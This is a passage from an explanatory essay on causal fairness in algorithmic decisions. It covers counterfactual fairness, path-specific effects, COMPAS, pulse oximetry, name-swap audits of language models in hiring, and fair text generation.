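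The definition compares probabilities, so it does not quite guarantee each person the same result. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, construct an odd case in which a coin toss determines whether someone is charming and nobody records it. A predictor gives short people a 1 if they are charming and tall people a 1 if they are not. Changing anyone's height would reverse their result, but their chance of a 1, given the record, is one half either way, so the predictor satisfies the definition. Silva (2024), who helped write the original definition, argues in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that the difference between equal chances and equal results is unimportant in practice.

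*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) requires that, among people with the same record, the expected decision stay the same when the attribute changes. For a yes-or-no decision, this is equivalent to the original definition, because the average is the probability of a yes. For other decisions, it is weaker. A bank that lends every man $10,000 and tosses a coin to lend each woman either $20,000 or nothing treats the sexes alike on average but violates the original definition.

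### One applicant, two scores

In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) write the condition for a policy as $\pi(a\mid s,x)=\pi(a\mid s',X(s'))$, where $X(s')$ denotes the covariates the person would have had if their sensitive attribute had been $s'$. They illustrate it with Nancy, a college applicant who scored 59 on a test and would have scored 50 as a man.

In the simplest model that produces these numbers, the score equals a background factor $U$, plus 9 if the applicant is female. Nancy scored 59, so her $U$ is $59-9=50$. If she were male, $U$ would stay the same but she would not get the 9 points, so her score would be 50.

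Suppose the college admits everyone who scores at least 55. It admits Nancy but would have rejected her as a man, so the rule is not counterfactually fair, even though the college never looks at anyone's sex. Now suppose it instead admits everyone whose background factor is at least 49. Nancy's factor is 50 whether she is a woman or a man, so she gets in either way. Sex doesn't change any other applicant's factor either, so this rule is counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that the protected attribute does not influence, directly or indirectly.

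To apply the fair rule, the college has to subtract 9 points from every woman's score, so it must know who is a woman. It will also reject a woman who scored 55 and admit a man with the same score. Under the model this is consistent, because her factor is 46 and his is 55.

### Unawareness, parity and equal error rates

Three older criteria need no causal model. *Fairness through unawareness* bars the decision maker from using the protected attribute. *Demographic parity* requires the same rate of favourable decisions in each group. *Equality of opportunity* requires the same rate of favourable decisions in each group among people who would succeed.

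To compare them, suppose the background factor is spread evenly between 40 and 70 among both men and women, and an applicant graduates if and only if their score is at least 55.

| Criterion | Admit if score is at least 55 | Admit if factor is at least 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | Met | Violated |
| Demographic parity | Violated: 80% of women, 50% of men | Met: 70% of each |
| Equality of opportunity | Met: all future graduates | Violated: 87.5% of women who would graduate, 100% of men who would |
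| Counterfactual fairness | Violated | Met |

Unawareness, or leaving the protected attribute out of the model, fails because other variables carry information about the attribute. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Members of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so a price based on the car alone overcharges them. If the relations are linear, adding race to the regression fixes the problem, because the regression can then subtract the part of the preference for red that is unrelated to aggression. This does not work when race also affects the outcome, because the regression will then use race to predict the outcome.

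The law may forbid using race or gender to correct unfair decisions. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology firm, found differences in loan pricing by race and gender that risk did not explain, although the pricing algorithm was neutral on its face. A model that used race and gender could have reduced these differences, but according to the audit, US law would count this as discrimination.

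The conflict with equality of opportunity is more troubling. In the example, the nine points that women gain on the test also help them to graduate, so the fair rule admits 40% of the men who will fail. Kusner and colleagues accept this kind of consequence. They argue that if race or sex affects who repays a loan or finishes a degree, the outcome itself reflects an unfair world and should not be the basis of the decision. Silva concedes that the person accepted may not benefit. For example, a business owner with prejudiced customers is more likely to default, and a fair loan does not change their prejudice. Silva proposes that institutions bear more of the cost of failure, for instance through public funds that cover part of the loan. That policy is reasonable, but if a bank adopts the fair rule without it, a borrower who defaults is left with the debt.

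Counterfactual fairness in this basic form also removes influences that many people would consider legitimate. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* that demographic parity is too strict when the attribute affects something the decision maker needs to know, such as the number of a defendant's earlier offences. The same objection applies to counterfactual fairness, because its definition makes no exception for such variables. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that a causal requirement of this kind can force a college to admit everyone with the same probability.

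### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tested their definition on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They predicted each student's first-year average grade from race, sex, earlier college grades and the score on the LSAT, the law schools' entrance test. They believed that race and sex influenced both the college grades and the LSAT scores, so a fair predictor could not use those grades or scores directly. They fitted the predictors on 80% of the students and measured the error on the rest.

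| Predictor | Inputs | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | College grades, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | College grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K | Inferred "knowledge" | 0.929 |
| Fair Add | Parts of college grades and LSAT that race and sex do not explain | 0.918 |

Fair K assumes that an unobserved quantity, knowledge, affects the grades and the test score and is independent of race and sex. It estimates each student's knowledge from the record and uses only that estimate to make its prediction. Fair Add works like the correction to Nancy's score. It predicts college grades and LSAT from race and sex, then uses only the differences between the actual and predicted values. Fair K's error was 6.4% higher than the full predictor's and 3.9% higher than the unaware predictor's. For Fair Add, the increases were 5.2% and 2.7%.

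To see whether the ordinary predictors were fair, the team assumed that the knowledge model was true and used it to simulate the same students with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the full predictor's results, and shifted the unaware predictor's less. Changing sex made little difference to either, because sex had little influence on grades and scores in the fitted model. Because all these counterfactuals come from the assumed model, the experiment shows how to build and check a fair predictor given the right model, and how much accuracy is lost, but it cannot establish that either predictor was fair to real students.

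Fair Add assumes that its leftover parts are background factors independent of race and sex. This assumption can be tested, because if it holds, the leftover parts should have the same distribution in every group. Rosenblatt and Witter repeated the experiment and compared four groups defined by race and sex. The leftover parts differed clearly between groups, especially for the LSAT, and so did Fair Add's predictions. Fair K's predictions showed no detectable difference. Fair Add, which sacrificed less accuracy than Fair K, therefore relied on an assumption that the data contradict.

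### Why data often cannot settle the matter

Passing such a test is not enough, because different models can fit all the data and still imply different scores for the same person. In the college example, men's scores are spread evenly from 40 to 70 and women's from 49 to 79. A model in which every woman gains 9 points fits these facts. So does a model in which changing applicants' sex would reverse their ranking, so that each applicant's scores as a woman and as a man add up to 119. Under this second model, Nancy, who scored 59, would have scored 60 as a man, so she would pass the cut-off of 55 either way. But a woman who scored 75 would have scored 44 as a man. The rule that subtracts 9 from women's scores admits her but would have rejected her as a man, so it is unfair to her under this model, even though it is fair to everyone under the first.

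The reversal is far-fetched, but many less extreme models are possible. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the score an applicant would get as a woman and the score the same applicant would get as a man. It is 1 in the "add 9" model and −1 in the reversal. No data can reveal $\rho$, just as no trial could distinguish the two drug models in the first section. Kusner and colleagues call the untestable parts of such a model conjectures, and suggest requiring approximate fairness under several competing models at once.

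Another response is to report a range. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, assume a causal graph but do not specify its equations. A theorem shows that a limited number of values for each unobserved factor is enough to reproduce both the observed data and the counterfactual quantity of interest, even though the factors could in principle take infinitely many. In one of their examples, which has four yes-or-no variables, 17 values per factor are enough. Their algorithm repeatedly samples models that fit the data, computes the effect of changing the attribute in each one, and reports the interval containing the middle 95% of the results.

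They applied it to COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They measured how changing a defendant's sex, age or race would alter the probability of a high score (above 5 out of 10).

- *Sex.* A woman charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two earlier offences would have been between 8 and 47 percentage points more likely to get a high score as a man. A woman charged with a felony who had more than two would have been between 2 and 41 points less likely.
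- *Age.* A defendant under 30 charged with a misdemeanour, with more than two earlier offences, would have been between 3 and 37 points more likely to get a high score if over 30.
- *Race.* The effect was exactly zero.

The intervals for sex and age show the direction of each effect but barely narrow down its size. They also depend on how the algorithm samples models, so they are narrower than the full range the data allow.

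The zero effect of race on the score follows from the causal graph and was not estimated. Rho and colleagues derived the graph partly from the data and partly from their own background knowledge, and it contains no causal path from race to the score. Yet African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. The analysis attributes this gap to unobserved factors associated with both race and the score, possibly including where people live. The graph is open to doubt, because an introductory example in the same paper has an arrow from race to criminal record, on the grounds that judges may be stricter with some defendants. If that arrow belongs in the graph, race can affect the score through the record, and the effect may not be zero. Rho and colleagues argue that the gap should count as unfair, since an algorithm can use a postcode to treat people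 differently by race.

### Is it only demographic parity?

The rule based on Nancy's background factor admits 70% of each sex, so it also satisfies demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are basically equivalent, and they offer a theorem in each direction.

Their proof that counterfactual fairness leads to parity assumes that the background factors are independent of the protected attribute. If the attribute is sex, men and women then have the same mix of background factors, and since a change of sex would not alter anyone's chances, both groups must receive favourable decisions at the same rate. Silva accepts this result for the simplest causal models. The result fails when something else links the attribute to the variables behind the decision. COMPAS would be an example if the disputed graph were right, because the score would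 be counterfactually fair by race and still have a 25-point gap.

To argue the opposite direction, that parity implies counterfactual fairness, Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies parity and declare its output to be the background factor. The prediction then depends only on that factor, so it is counterfactually fair. They call this causal model trivial and acknowledge an earlier result by Nilforoshan and colleagues that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the causal model is fixed. Silva objects that calling a number computed from a prediction a background factor does not make it a cause of anyone's test score. In Silva's counterexample, an analyst rescales each person's score using the average and spread of their group. The rescaled score satisfies parity whatever the correlation $\rho$ between a person's two potential scores, but it is in general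 counterfactually unfair unless $\rho$ is 1.

Silva is right that demographic parity and counterfactual fairness are not equivalent. Suppose the college admitted the men with the highest 70% of factors and the women with the lowest 70%. This satisfies parity, but if every woman gains 9 points, many of the best women are rejected who would be admitted if they were men. One can invent a causal model under which the rule is fair, but its fairness should be judged by how sex actually affects scores.

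Rosenblatt and Witter nevertheless have a practical point. One of their benchmarks ranks each student within their own group and assigns the prediction at the same rank in the whole population. This procedure satisfies parity and needs no causal model. Its error in their law-school experiment was 0.921, compared with 0.936 for Fair K. When there is only one score, the procedure is also counterfactually fair if everyone would have the same rank within the other group as in their own, as in the "add 9" model. An institution that assumes such a model could therefore get the same decisions from parity and a ranking. The causal model matters more when the attribute and the background factors are related, or when only some of the attribute's influences are objectionable.

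They also complain that the fair predictors rank people within a group very differently, as Fair K and Fair Add did with 40 randomly chosen Black men. Silva replies that first-year grades are so noisy that even an ordinary regression ranks students poorly. That explains some of the disagreement, but a rejected applicant could still reasonably ask why one "fair" model ranked him near the top and another near the bottom.

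### Swapping a name in a prompt

Auditors of language models often run a simpler test, in which they give a model a job or loan application, change the applicant's name or stated race, and compare the answers. Researchers may call this a counterfactual audit, but it does not test counterfactual fairness, because the rest of the application stays the same. The audit compares $\pi(a\mid s,x)$ with $\pi(a\mid s',x)$, whereas counterfactual fairness also replaces $x$ with the record the person would have had under $s'$.

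The two tests can give opposite results. The swap test compares Nancy, who scored 59, with a man who scored 59. Counterfactual fairness compares her with the man she would have been, who would have scored 50. The cut-off of 55 passes the swap test but fails counterfactual fairness. The rule based on the background factor passes counterfactual fairness but fails the swap test, because it rejects a woman who scored 55 and admits a man with the same score.

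A name swap measures how much a decision depends directly on the name. Kusner and colleagues describe randomised names as a change in "race perception", which is one aspect of race. Names are an imperfect cue because they also suggest social class, and removing them does not hide an applicant's identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that models make racist decisions from dialect alone and that résumés without identifying details still reveal demographic identity through their prose. However, the swap test needs few causal assumptions. An auditor can submit the same application under both names and see both answers.

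Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted a well-known field experiment in which researchers sent employers fictitious applications. They gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real US job postings. The profiles in each pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively White, and the model decided whether to call each candidate for a phone screen. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, somewhat more than the 1.6 points in the field experiment on large US employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four had no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train models after the initial stage caused the reversal. The results are consistent with that explanation, but the study did not test it and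 included only one model from 2023.

The average gap also understates how often the name mattered. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, gave the two profiles different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average because some favoured the White name and others the Black one. Some may reflect the particular names rather than race, since almost any change to a prompt can alter an answer.

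Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, covered lending and medical triage as well as hiring. They took 12 applicant profiles in each field, attached 40 names to each, and sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and other groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, applicants with Black names were rated 0.047 points higher than those with White names (interval 0.002 to 0.092), and the gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points (interval included zero). Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any demographic difference in the rankings.

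These results conflict less with those of Gao and colleagues than they seem to. Vohra and Ravikiran averaged over five models, so a gap of one point in a single model would move their average by only 0.2 points. Their rankings were also too imprecise to rule out a small penalty in lending and triage. The models often recognised the test, too. When the applications in a ranking differed only in the names, the models tied them every time and, when asked openly about the purpose, identified the request as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their conclusions about rankings on sets in which the applicants' qualifications also varied. Those rankings still allowed ties, so a system that must put applicants in strict order could behave differently.

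Both audits examined a decision made in one step. Employers may instead have one model summarise each résumé and another judge the summaries. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied nearly a million such summaries by four models. They found that changing the name left the facts largely the same but slightly shifted the evaluative language, mostly in extreme cases. In their simulated hiring process, these shifts made decisions less stable without consistently favouring one group. An audit of average gaps could miss this pattern.

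## Path-specific effects: which influences of race or sex are allowed

An audit that swaps names detects only the direct influence of race or sex on a decision. Counterfactual fairness forbids every influence, including those that run through schooling or test scores. Many people hold a view in between, that an employer may reject a woman who lacks a licence the job requires, even if fewer women than men have one, but may not reject her for being a woman. To state that view precisely, one has to judge each causal path from the protected attribute to the decision. A *permitted path* is one along which the attribute may legitimately influence the decision.

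The standard example is a dispute over admissions at Berkeley, which *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) takes from Judea Pearl. The university admitted a lower share of women than of men. But women had applied to more competitive departments, and among applicants to the same department they were slightly more likely than men to get in. Sex therefore influenced admission through the choice of department, $S\to M\to A$, and there was no sign in the figures of a direct influence against women, $S\to A$. People who agree about these figures can still disagree about whether to allow the path through department choice. Someone who accepts department choice as a legitimate reason will see no discrimination against women, while someone else might ask why the university offered so few places in the subjects women preferred.

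### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose an employer approves some applicants for interview. Let $S$ be an applicant's group, 0 or 1, and let $M=1$ if the applicant holds a qualification relevant to the job. $A(s)$ is the decision the applicant would get as a member of group $s$, and $M(s)$ is the qualification they would then have. The *nested counterfactual* $A(s,M(s'))$ is the decision they would get if the employer treated them as a member of group $s$ but their qualification was what it would have been in group $s'$. When $s$ and $s'$ differ, this combines two situations that no applicant is ever in at once. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, compare this to wearing a nicotine patch, which gives a person a smoker's dose of nicotine but a non-smoker's exposure to smoke.

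The *direct effect* of belonging to group 1 instead of group 0 is $E[A(1,M(0))]-E[A(0)]$, the effect of changing how the employer treats the group while keeping qualifications the same. The *indirect effect* is $E[A(1)]-E[A(1,M(0))]$, the effect of then changing the qualifications. They add up to the total effect, $E[A(1)]-E[A(0)]$.

In this example, 70% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 hold the qualification. The employer approves 80% of qualified and 30% of unqualified applicants from group 0, but only 60% and 20% from group 1. Assume that no other variable influences both group and approval, both group and qualification, or both qualification and approval. The average approval rate for each combination is then:

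| | Qualifications as in group 0 | Qualifications as in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rule for group 0 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Approval rule for group 1 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

The observed gap is $0.36-0.65=-0.29$. The direct effect, down the first column, is $0.48-0.65=-0.17$, and the indirect effect, along the bottom row, is $0.36-0.48=-0.12$. If the qualification is a legitimate reason and group membership is not, 17 of the 29 percentage points are unfair.

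If we change the qualification rate first and the decision rule second, the approval rate still goes from 0.65 to 0.36, but the indirect effect is −0.15 and the direct effect is −0.14. The split depends on the order because being qualified raises the approval rate by 50 points in group 0 but only 40 in group 1. Rho and colleagues measure both effects starting from group 0, which here would give a direct effect of −0.17 and an indirect effect of −0.15, together more than the gap. Anyone who reports how much of a gap is direct should therefore also report the order. The difference also matters in practice, because applying group 0's rule to everyone would leave a gap of 15 points, whereas applying group 1's rule would leave 12.

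The average direct effect can be zero even when the employer takes group membership into account. Suppose the employer approved 86% of qualified applicants from group 1, 6 points more than in group 0, and 16% of unqualified applicants, 14 points fewer than in group 0. Averaged over group 0's mix of qualifications, these differences would cancel exactly. Yet an unqualified applicant from group 1 would have about half the chance of approval of one from group 0.

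### The part that no causal path explains

Groups can also differ for reasons that the protected attribute did not cause. Nabi and Shpitser construct an example in which the protected attribute is a criminal conviction, since some US states prohibit discrimination on that ground. Half the applicants are men, and 99% of the men and 1% of the women have a conviction. An employer hires 6% of men with a conviction and 20% of men without one, and 1% of women with a conviction and 5% of women without one. A conviction therefore reduces the chance of being hired by at least 70% for both sexes. But people with convictions are hired slightly more often overall (5.95% against 5.15%), because nearly all of them are men and the employer prefers men.

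To account for such cases, a third component is needed, the *spurious effect*. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, use a decomposition of the observed gap that Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim published in 2018. With the signs arranged so that the parts add up, it is

$$\begin{aligned}E[A\mid S=1]-E[A\mid S=0]={}&\underbrace{E[A(1,M(0))-A(0)\mid S=0]}_{\text{direct}}\\&+\underbrace{E[A(1)-A(1,M(0))\mid S=0]}_{\text{indirect}}\\&+\underbrace{E[A(1)\mid S=1]-E[A(1)\mid S=0]}_{\text{spurious}}\end{aligned}$$

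The first two terms describe what would change for members of group 0 if they belonged to group 1. The third, the spurious effect, compares the groups as if everyone belonged to group 1, so group membership cannot cause any difference that remains. In the hiring example, a conviction would lower the hiring rate of people without one by 4.1 points. The spurious effect adds 4.9 points, which gives the observed gap of plus 0.8. An auditor who looked only at that gap would conclude that the employer does not penalize convictions.

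### When data can reveal the effect of a path

Nobody can observe $A(1,M(0))$, but under certain assumptions its average follows from recorded data:

$$E[A(1,M(0))]=\sum_{x,m}E[A\mid S=1,M=m,X=x]\;P(M=m\mid S=0,X=x)\;P(X=x)$$

Here $X$ stands for covariates that the protected attribute does not influence. The formula averages the approval rates of group 1 over the qualifications of group 0. In the interview example, which has no $X$, it gives $0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.2=0.48$.

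Besides consistency and overlap, the formula requires that, among people with the same $X$, no hidden variable influences more than one of the attribute, the mediator and the decision. It also requires $A(1,m)$ to be independent of $M(0)$ among these people. Even a perfect experiment could not test this last condition, because it relates what would happen to the same applicant as a member of each group. The condition follows from a causal graph whose background factors are all independent, but the analyst then has to defend that independence.

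Two problems can make the effect of a path impossible to identify. The first is a hidden common cause of the mediator and the decision. If a mentor helps some applicants qualify and also recommends them to the employer, part of the qualification's apparent effect on the decision is due to the mentor's recommendation.

The second problem arises when a permitted and a forbidden path share a mediator and then separate. Suppose education influences the decision both directly and through an applicant's previous salary, and an analyst wants only the effect along $S\to\text{education}\to A$. The employer would have to see the education the applicant would have had in group 1, together with the salary that would have followed from their education in group 0. We can't learn from data how these two values go together, because we only observe each applicant's education and salary under one group. Researchers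 call education a *recanting witness* here, because it would have to take different values along the two paths for the same person. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, state that in graphs with independent background factors, a path-specific effect is identified if and only if there is no recanting witness. The analyst can avoid the problem here by permitting both paths through education or forbidding both.

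When an effect is not identified, Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the hidden variable, computing bounds, or constraining a larger set of paths whose combined effect is identified. The last option works only if the effects along those paths have the same sign, because otherwise a helpful effect on one path can mask a harmful one on another. They reject an earlier proposal to delete arrows from the graph until the effect can be computed, calling it "redefining success". They are right, because a correction that is fair in the altered graph may leave the actual discrimination in place.

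### How the main proposals differ

Judging every path in a large graph is tedious, so Kilbertus and colleagues label variables instead. A *resolving variable* is one that the protected attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. Some people would count department choice at Berkeley as one. A *proxy* is a variable that the attribute influences and that should not affect the decision, such as a name or the language someone speaks at home. The "skeptic" viewpoint treats every path from the attribute to the decision as suspect unless a resolving variable lies on it, while the "benevolent" viewpoint accepts every path that doesn't pass through a proxy. If nobody has labeled any of the variables on a path, only the benevolent viewpoint allows it.

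Under their definition, there is no *proxy discrimination* if intervening to set the proxy to any value leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged. Hiding the proxy may not achieve this. Suppose past employers discriminated against a distinctive name, so applicants who have it also have two years less work experience than they otherwise would. An employer who hides the names still uses the reduced experience, but one who sees them can add the two years back. The correction must use the effect of the name itself, because the difference in average experience between people with and without the name also includes other influences of ethnicity, which need no correction under the benevolent viewpoint.

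Kilbertus and colleagues also show why the causal graph is needed. They treat two scenarios from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) as causal models. In one, the attribute influences the best predictor only through a resolving variable. In the other, it also influences the predictor along a path that no resolving variable blocks. Both models produce exactly the same data, so no fairness criterion computed from the data alone can distinguish them.

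Nabi and Shpitser work with the size of effects instead of labels. They define discrimination as the presence of an effect along forbidden paths, and look for the "fair world", the probability distribution closest to the actual one in which that effect lies within a chosen tolerance. To find it, they fit a model by maximum likelihood under that constraint. (One can impose a similar constraint when choosing a policy.) But new applicants come from the actual world, so some of their recorded values are not drawn from the fair distribution. Nabi and Shpitser average over those values, which can mean ignoring an applicant's own qualification even when it is a permitted reason for the decision. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, call this averaging inefficient, and avoid it by fitting the model to past records and new applicants together.

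Silvia Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2019) instead corrects the individual's record. Suppose a construction firm accepts differences in strength, but not career breaks for childcare, as a reason for treating men and women differently. A woman has five years of experience and a strength score of 60, and would have had seven years of experience as a man. Chiappa's approach gives her the decision that a man with seven years and a score of 60 would get. This keeps her own strength score, which averaging might discard, but it requires knowing how many years she would have had as a man, which usually cannot be determined from data.

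Zhang and Bareinboim's decomposition, which Drago Plečko and Bareinboim later developed into a broader framework, is mainly a diagnostic tool. It splits the gap an auditor observes into direct, indirect and spurious parts. Unlike the other proposals, it accounts for the entire gap, including the spurious part, which the attribute did not cause. People can then debate which parts to remove.

COMPAS, the reoffending score discussed above, shows why the assumed graph matters. Nabi and Shpitser compared African-American and white defendants, and assumed for illustration that prior convictions are a permitted reason even if race influences them. When they predicted actual reoffending without a constraint, the direct effect of race multiplied the predicted odds by 1.3. Constraining this factor to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while removing race from the model instead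 reduced it to 64.0%. They then approximated the COMPAS score itself, estimated that the direct effect of being African-American multiplied the odds by 2.1, and called the score "severely discriminatory".

Rho and colleagues, using a graph with no causal path from race to the COMPAS score, instead attributed the racial gap to a spurious effect. Neither analysis settles what causes the gap. An effect is direct only relative to the mediators in the graph, and Nabi and Shpitser's graph leaves out family history and social status, which COMPAS also uses. Any influence of race through those variables therefore counts as direct in their analysis, even though the company that made the score does not use race as an input.

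### Who decides, and what the law requires

Researchers in this field agree that data cannot determine which paths to permit. Nabi and Shpitser think the choice depends on the domain. A fitness test, for example, may be a fair reason to reject someone for construction work but not for accounting. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser would consult policymakers, legal experts or the public. *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (2020) does not address how to choose, but its methods let people compare predictions under different restrictions and see what each choice implies.

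This division of labour is sensible, but it gives considerable power to whoever draws up the list. In the interview example, the unfair gap is 17 points if the qualification is a permitted reason and 29 if it is not, so an employer who chooses the permitted paths has an incentive to include it. Permitting a mediator also excuses everything that led to it. If group 1 holds fewer qualifications because this employer used to refuse its members training, permitting the path lets the employer benefit from its own past discrimination. A reason may also be only partly legitimate, as when a job requires some strength but the test demands far more.

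In US law, *disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Nabi and Shpitser connect it to a 1996 federal appeals court ruling, which held that the central question in employment discrimination is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". For an employee in group 0, that means comparing $A(0)$ with $A(1,M(0))$, and the direct effect makes this comparison on average.

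*Disparate impact* concerns practices that look neutral but exclude one group disproportionately, whatever the motive. Under a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a selection rate below 80% of another group's may indicate discrimination. In the interview example, the ratio is 0.36 to 0.65, or 55%. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with *business necessity*. This defence goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court struck down diploma and test requirements that kept many Black workers out of better jobs and that the company could not link to job performance. Okanović and colleagues represent business necessity as a set of variables and exempt any path that passes through them. If the qualification is necessary, the employer in the example can defend the 12 percentage points of the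 gap that run through it, but not the other 17.

The translation is useful but loose. An employer who adopts a requirement to keep out one group commits disparate treatment, even though the influence runs through a mediator. The survey *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) found no single clear definition of the term, since some accounts rely on statistical dependence, others on causal effects and others on intentions. A disparate-impact claim also begins with the observed gap, so the plaintiff need not show that race caused the difference in qualifications, and the spurious part of the gap can count. The burden of proof resembles the skeptic viewpoint of Kilbertus and colleagues, since the employer must justify a practice once a plaintiff has shown that it causes a disparity.

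Federal enforcement has since retreated from disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to give such cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its civil-rights rules for organisations that receive federal funds. Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991, and neither step repealed that statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue under it. But an employer now has less reason to fear a federal investigation of an indirect effect than of a direct one.

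### Pulse oximeters and ventilation

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. It tends to overestimate the level in patients with dark skin, so doctors may miss a dangerous shortage. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether this error affects invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube. They used US intensive-care records from 37,222 admissions to hospitals across the country (eICU) and 4,897 admissions to a single Boston hospital (MIMIC-IV).

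Their graph has two groups of mediators between race and ventilation. One, $M$, contains laboratory results and vital signs. The other, $O$, contains the oximeter reading, the more accurate measurement from arterial blood, and the difference between them. The covariates $X$ are age, sex and scores for illness before intensive care. With $S=1$ for Black patients and $S=0$ for white patients, the effect of interest is

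$$E[A(1)]-E\big[A\big(1,\,O(0,M(1))\big)\big]$$

The second term treats a patient as Black in every respect except the oxygen measurements, which take the values they would have had for a white patient with the same laboratory results and vital signs. The team estimated this term with a doubly robust method like the one used for policy values, and rescaled its weights to average one. Rescaling made the estimates much more stable in simulations with known effects.

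| Effect through oxygen measurements | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ventilation, percentage points | −0.21 (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Length of first ventilation, hours | +2.3 (2.2 to 2.5) | +7.4 (6.9 to 7.9) |

The measurements made almost no difference to whether Black patients received ventilation, but were associated with longer ventilation once it began. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because doctors draw on enough other information when deciding whether to start. They also found that leaving out the other mediators, as earlier work had done, could inflate the estimated effect or reverse its direction.

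The results are limited evidence about the device. Because $O$ includes the patient's true oxygen level, the effect combines errors in the reading with any real difference in oxygen between the groups. The effect also cannot be identified if a hidden variable influences both $M$ and $O$, as Zhang and colleagues prove. The severity of a patient's lung disease on arrival would be such a variable, and the scores for earlier illness may not capture it. The Boston data also include only about 400 Black patients. Even a simple ventilation rate in a group of that size could have a margin of error of nearly five percentage points, so the narrow intervals in the table probably understate the uncertainty. The finding about duration deserves a follow-up study, but it does not yet show that the oximeter causes seven extra hours on a ventilator.

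### Removing chosen effects from generated text

Okanović and colleagues applied permitted paths to language models in October 2026. Their example is an analyst who needs fictional job applicants to test an employment service. The analyst gives a model each applicant's sex and age and asks for a story that includes education, employment and salary. The aim is to remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary but keep the effects that run through education. A filter that equalised the salaries of men and women would remove both kinds of effect.

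Their method, Causally Fair Generation, leaves the language model unchanged and controls the facts it writes about:

1. A language model identifies the variables in the request.
2. The system estimates how these variables are distributed in a real population, using survey data.
3. It obtains a causal graph from a library or from a language model's proposal.
4. The user chooses which effects to remove and which variables count as business necessities, and the system adjusts the survey data accordingly.
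5. The system draws an applicant's attributes from the adjusted data, instructs the language model to write a story with exactly those attributes, and checks the result.

In step 4, the system changes attributes in causal order and keeps each person's rank among similar people. Keeping rank fixed is another assumption about individuals that data cannot test. It matters most for exemptions that are not otherwise identified, such as when a user permits employment status but not the education that influenced it.

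The team tested four open models with up to 31 billion parameters on three US surveys and one synthetic population. When they removed all three kinds of effect, the average gap between groups fell from 6.56 to 0.54 percentage points for the last attribute in each story, such as salary or diabetes. For an attribute in the middle of the causal order, it fell from 8.65 to 0.64. When they permitted paths through education in the synthetic population, where the true effects are known, the gap in the share of people earning less than $50,000 fell from 9.27 to 4.15 points. Most of the remaining gap presumably runs through education, but these totals do not separate permitted effects from forbidden effects that the method failed to remove. In the same experiment, removal was incomplete when they targeted only the direct effect, which fell from 6.65 to 2.25 points.

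The gaps are small partly because of the design. The system chooses the attributes and the language model puts them into prose, so the experiment mainly shows that models can follow such instructions. In the runs the team checked, the stories matched the chosen attributes at least 98.7% of the time. But the evaluation recorded only categories such as education level and salary band, so the measured effects would not change if a model described equally paid men and women in different tones. Okanović and colleagues acknowledge that stereotypes may remain.

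The method also suits fictional people better than real ones. If a user supplies a real applicant's education and asks for a likely salary, the education already reflects any influence sex had on it. To remove that influence completely, the system would have to replace the applicant's education with a counterfactual one. That is acceptable in a test dataset, but an employer can't reasonably do it when assessing a real candidate.

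## What it means to change a person's race or sex in a model

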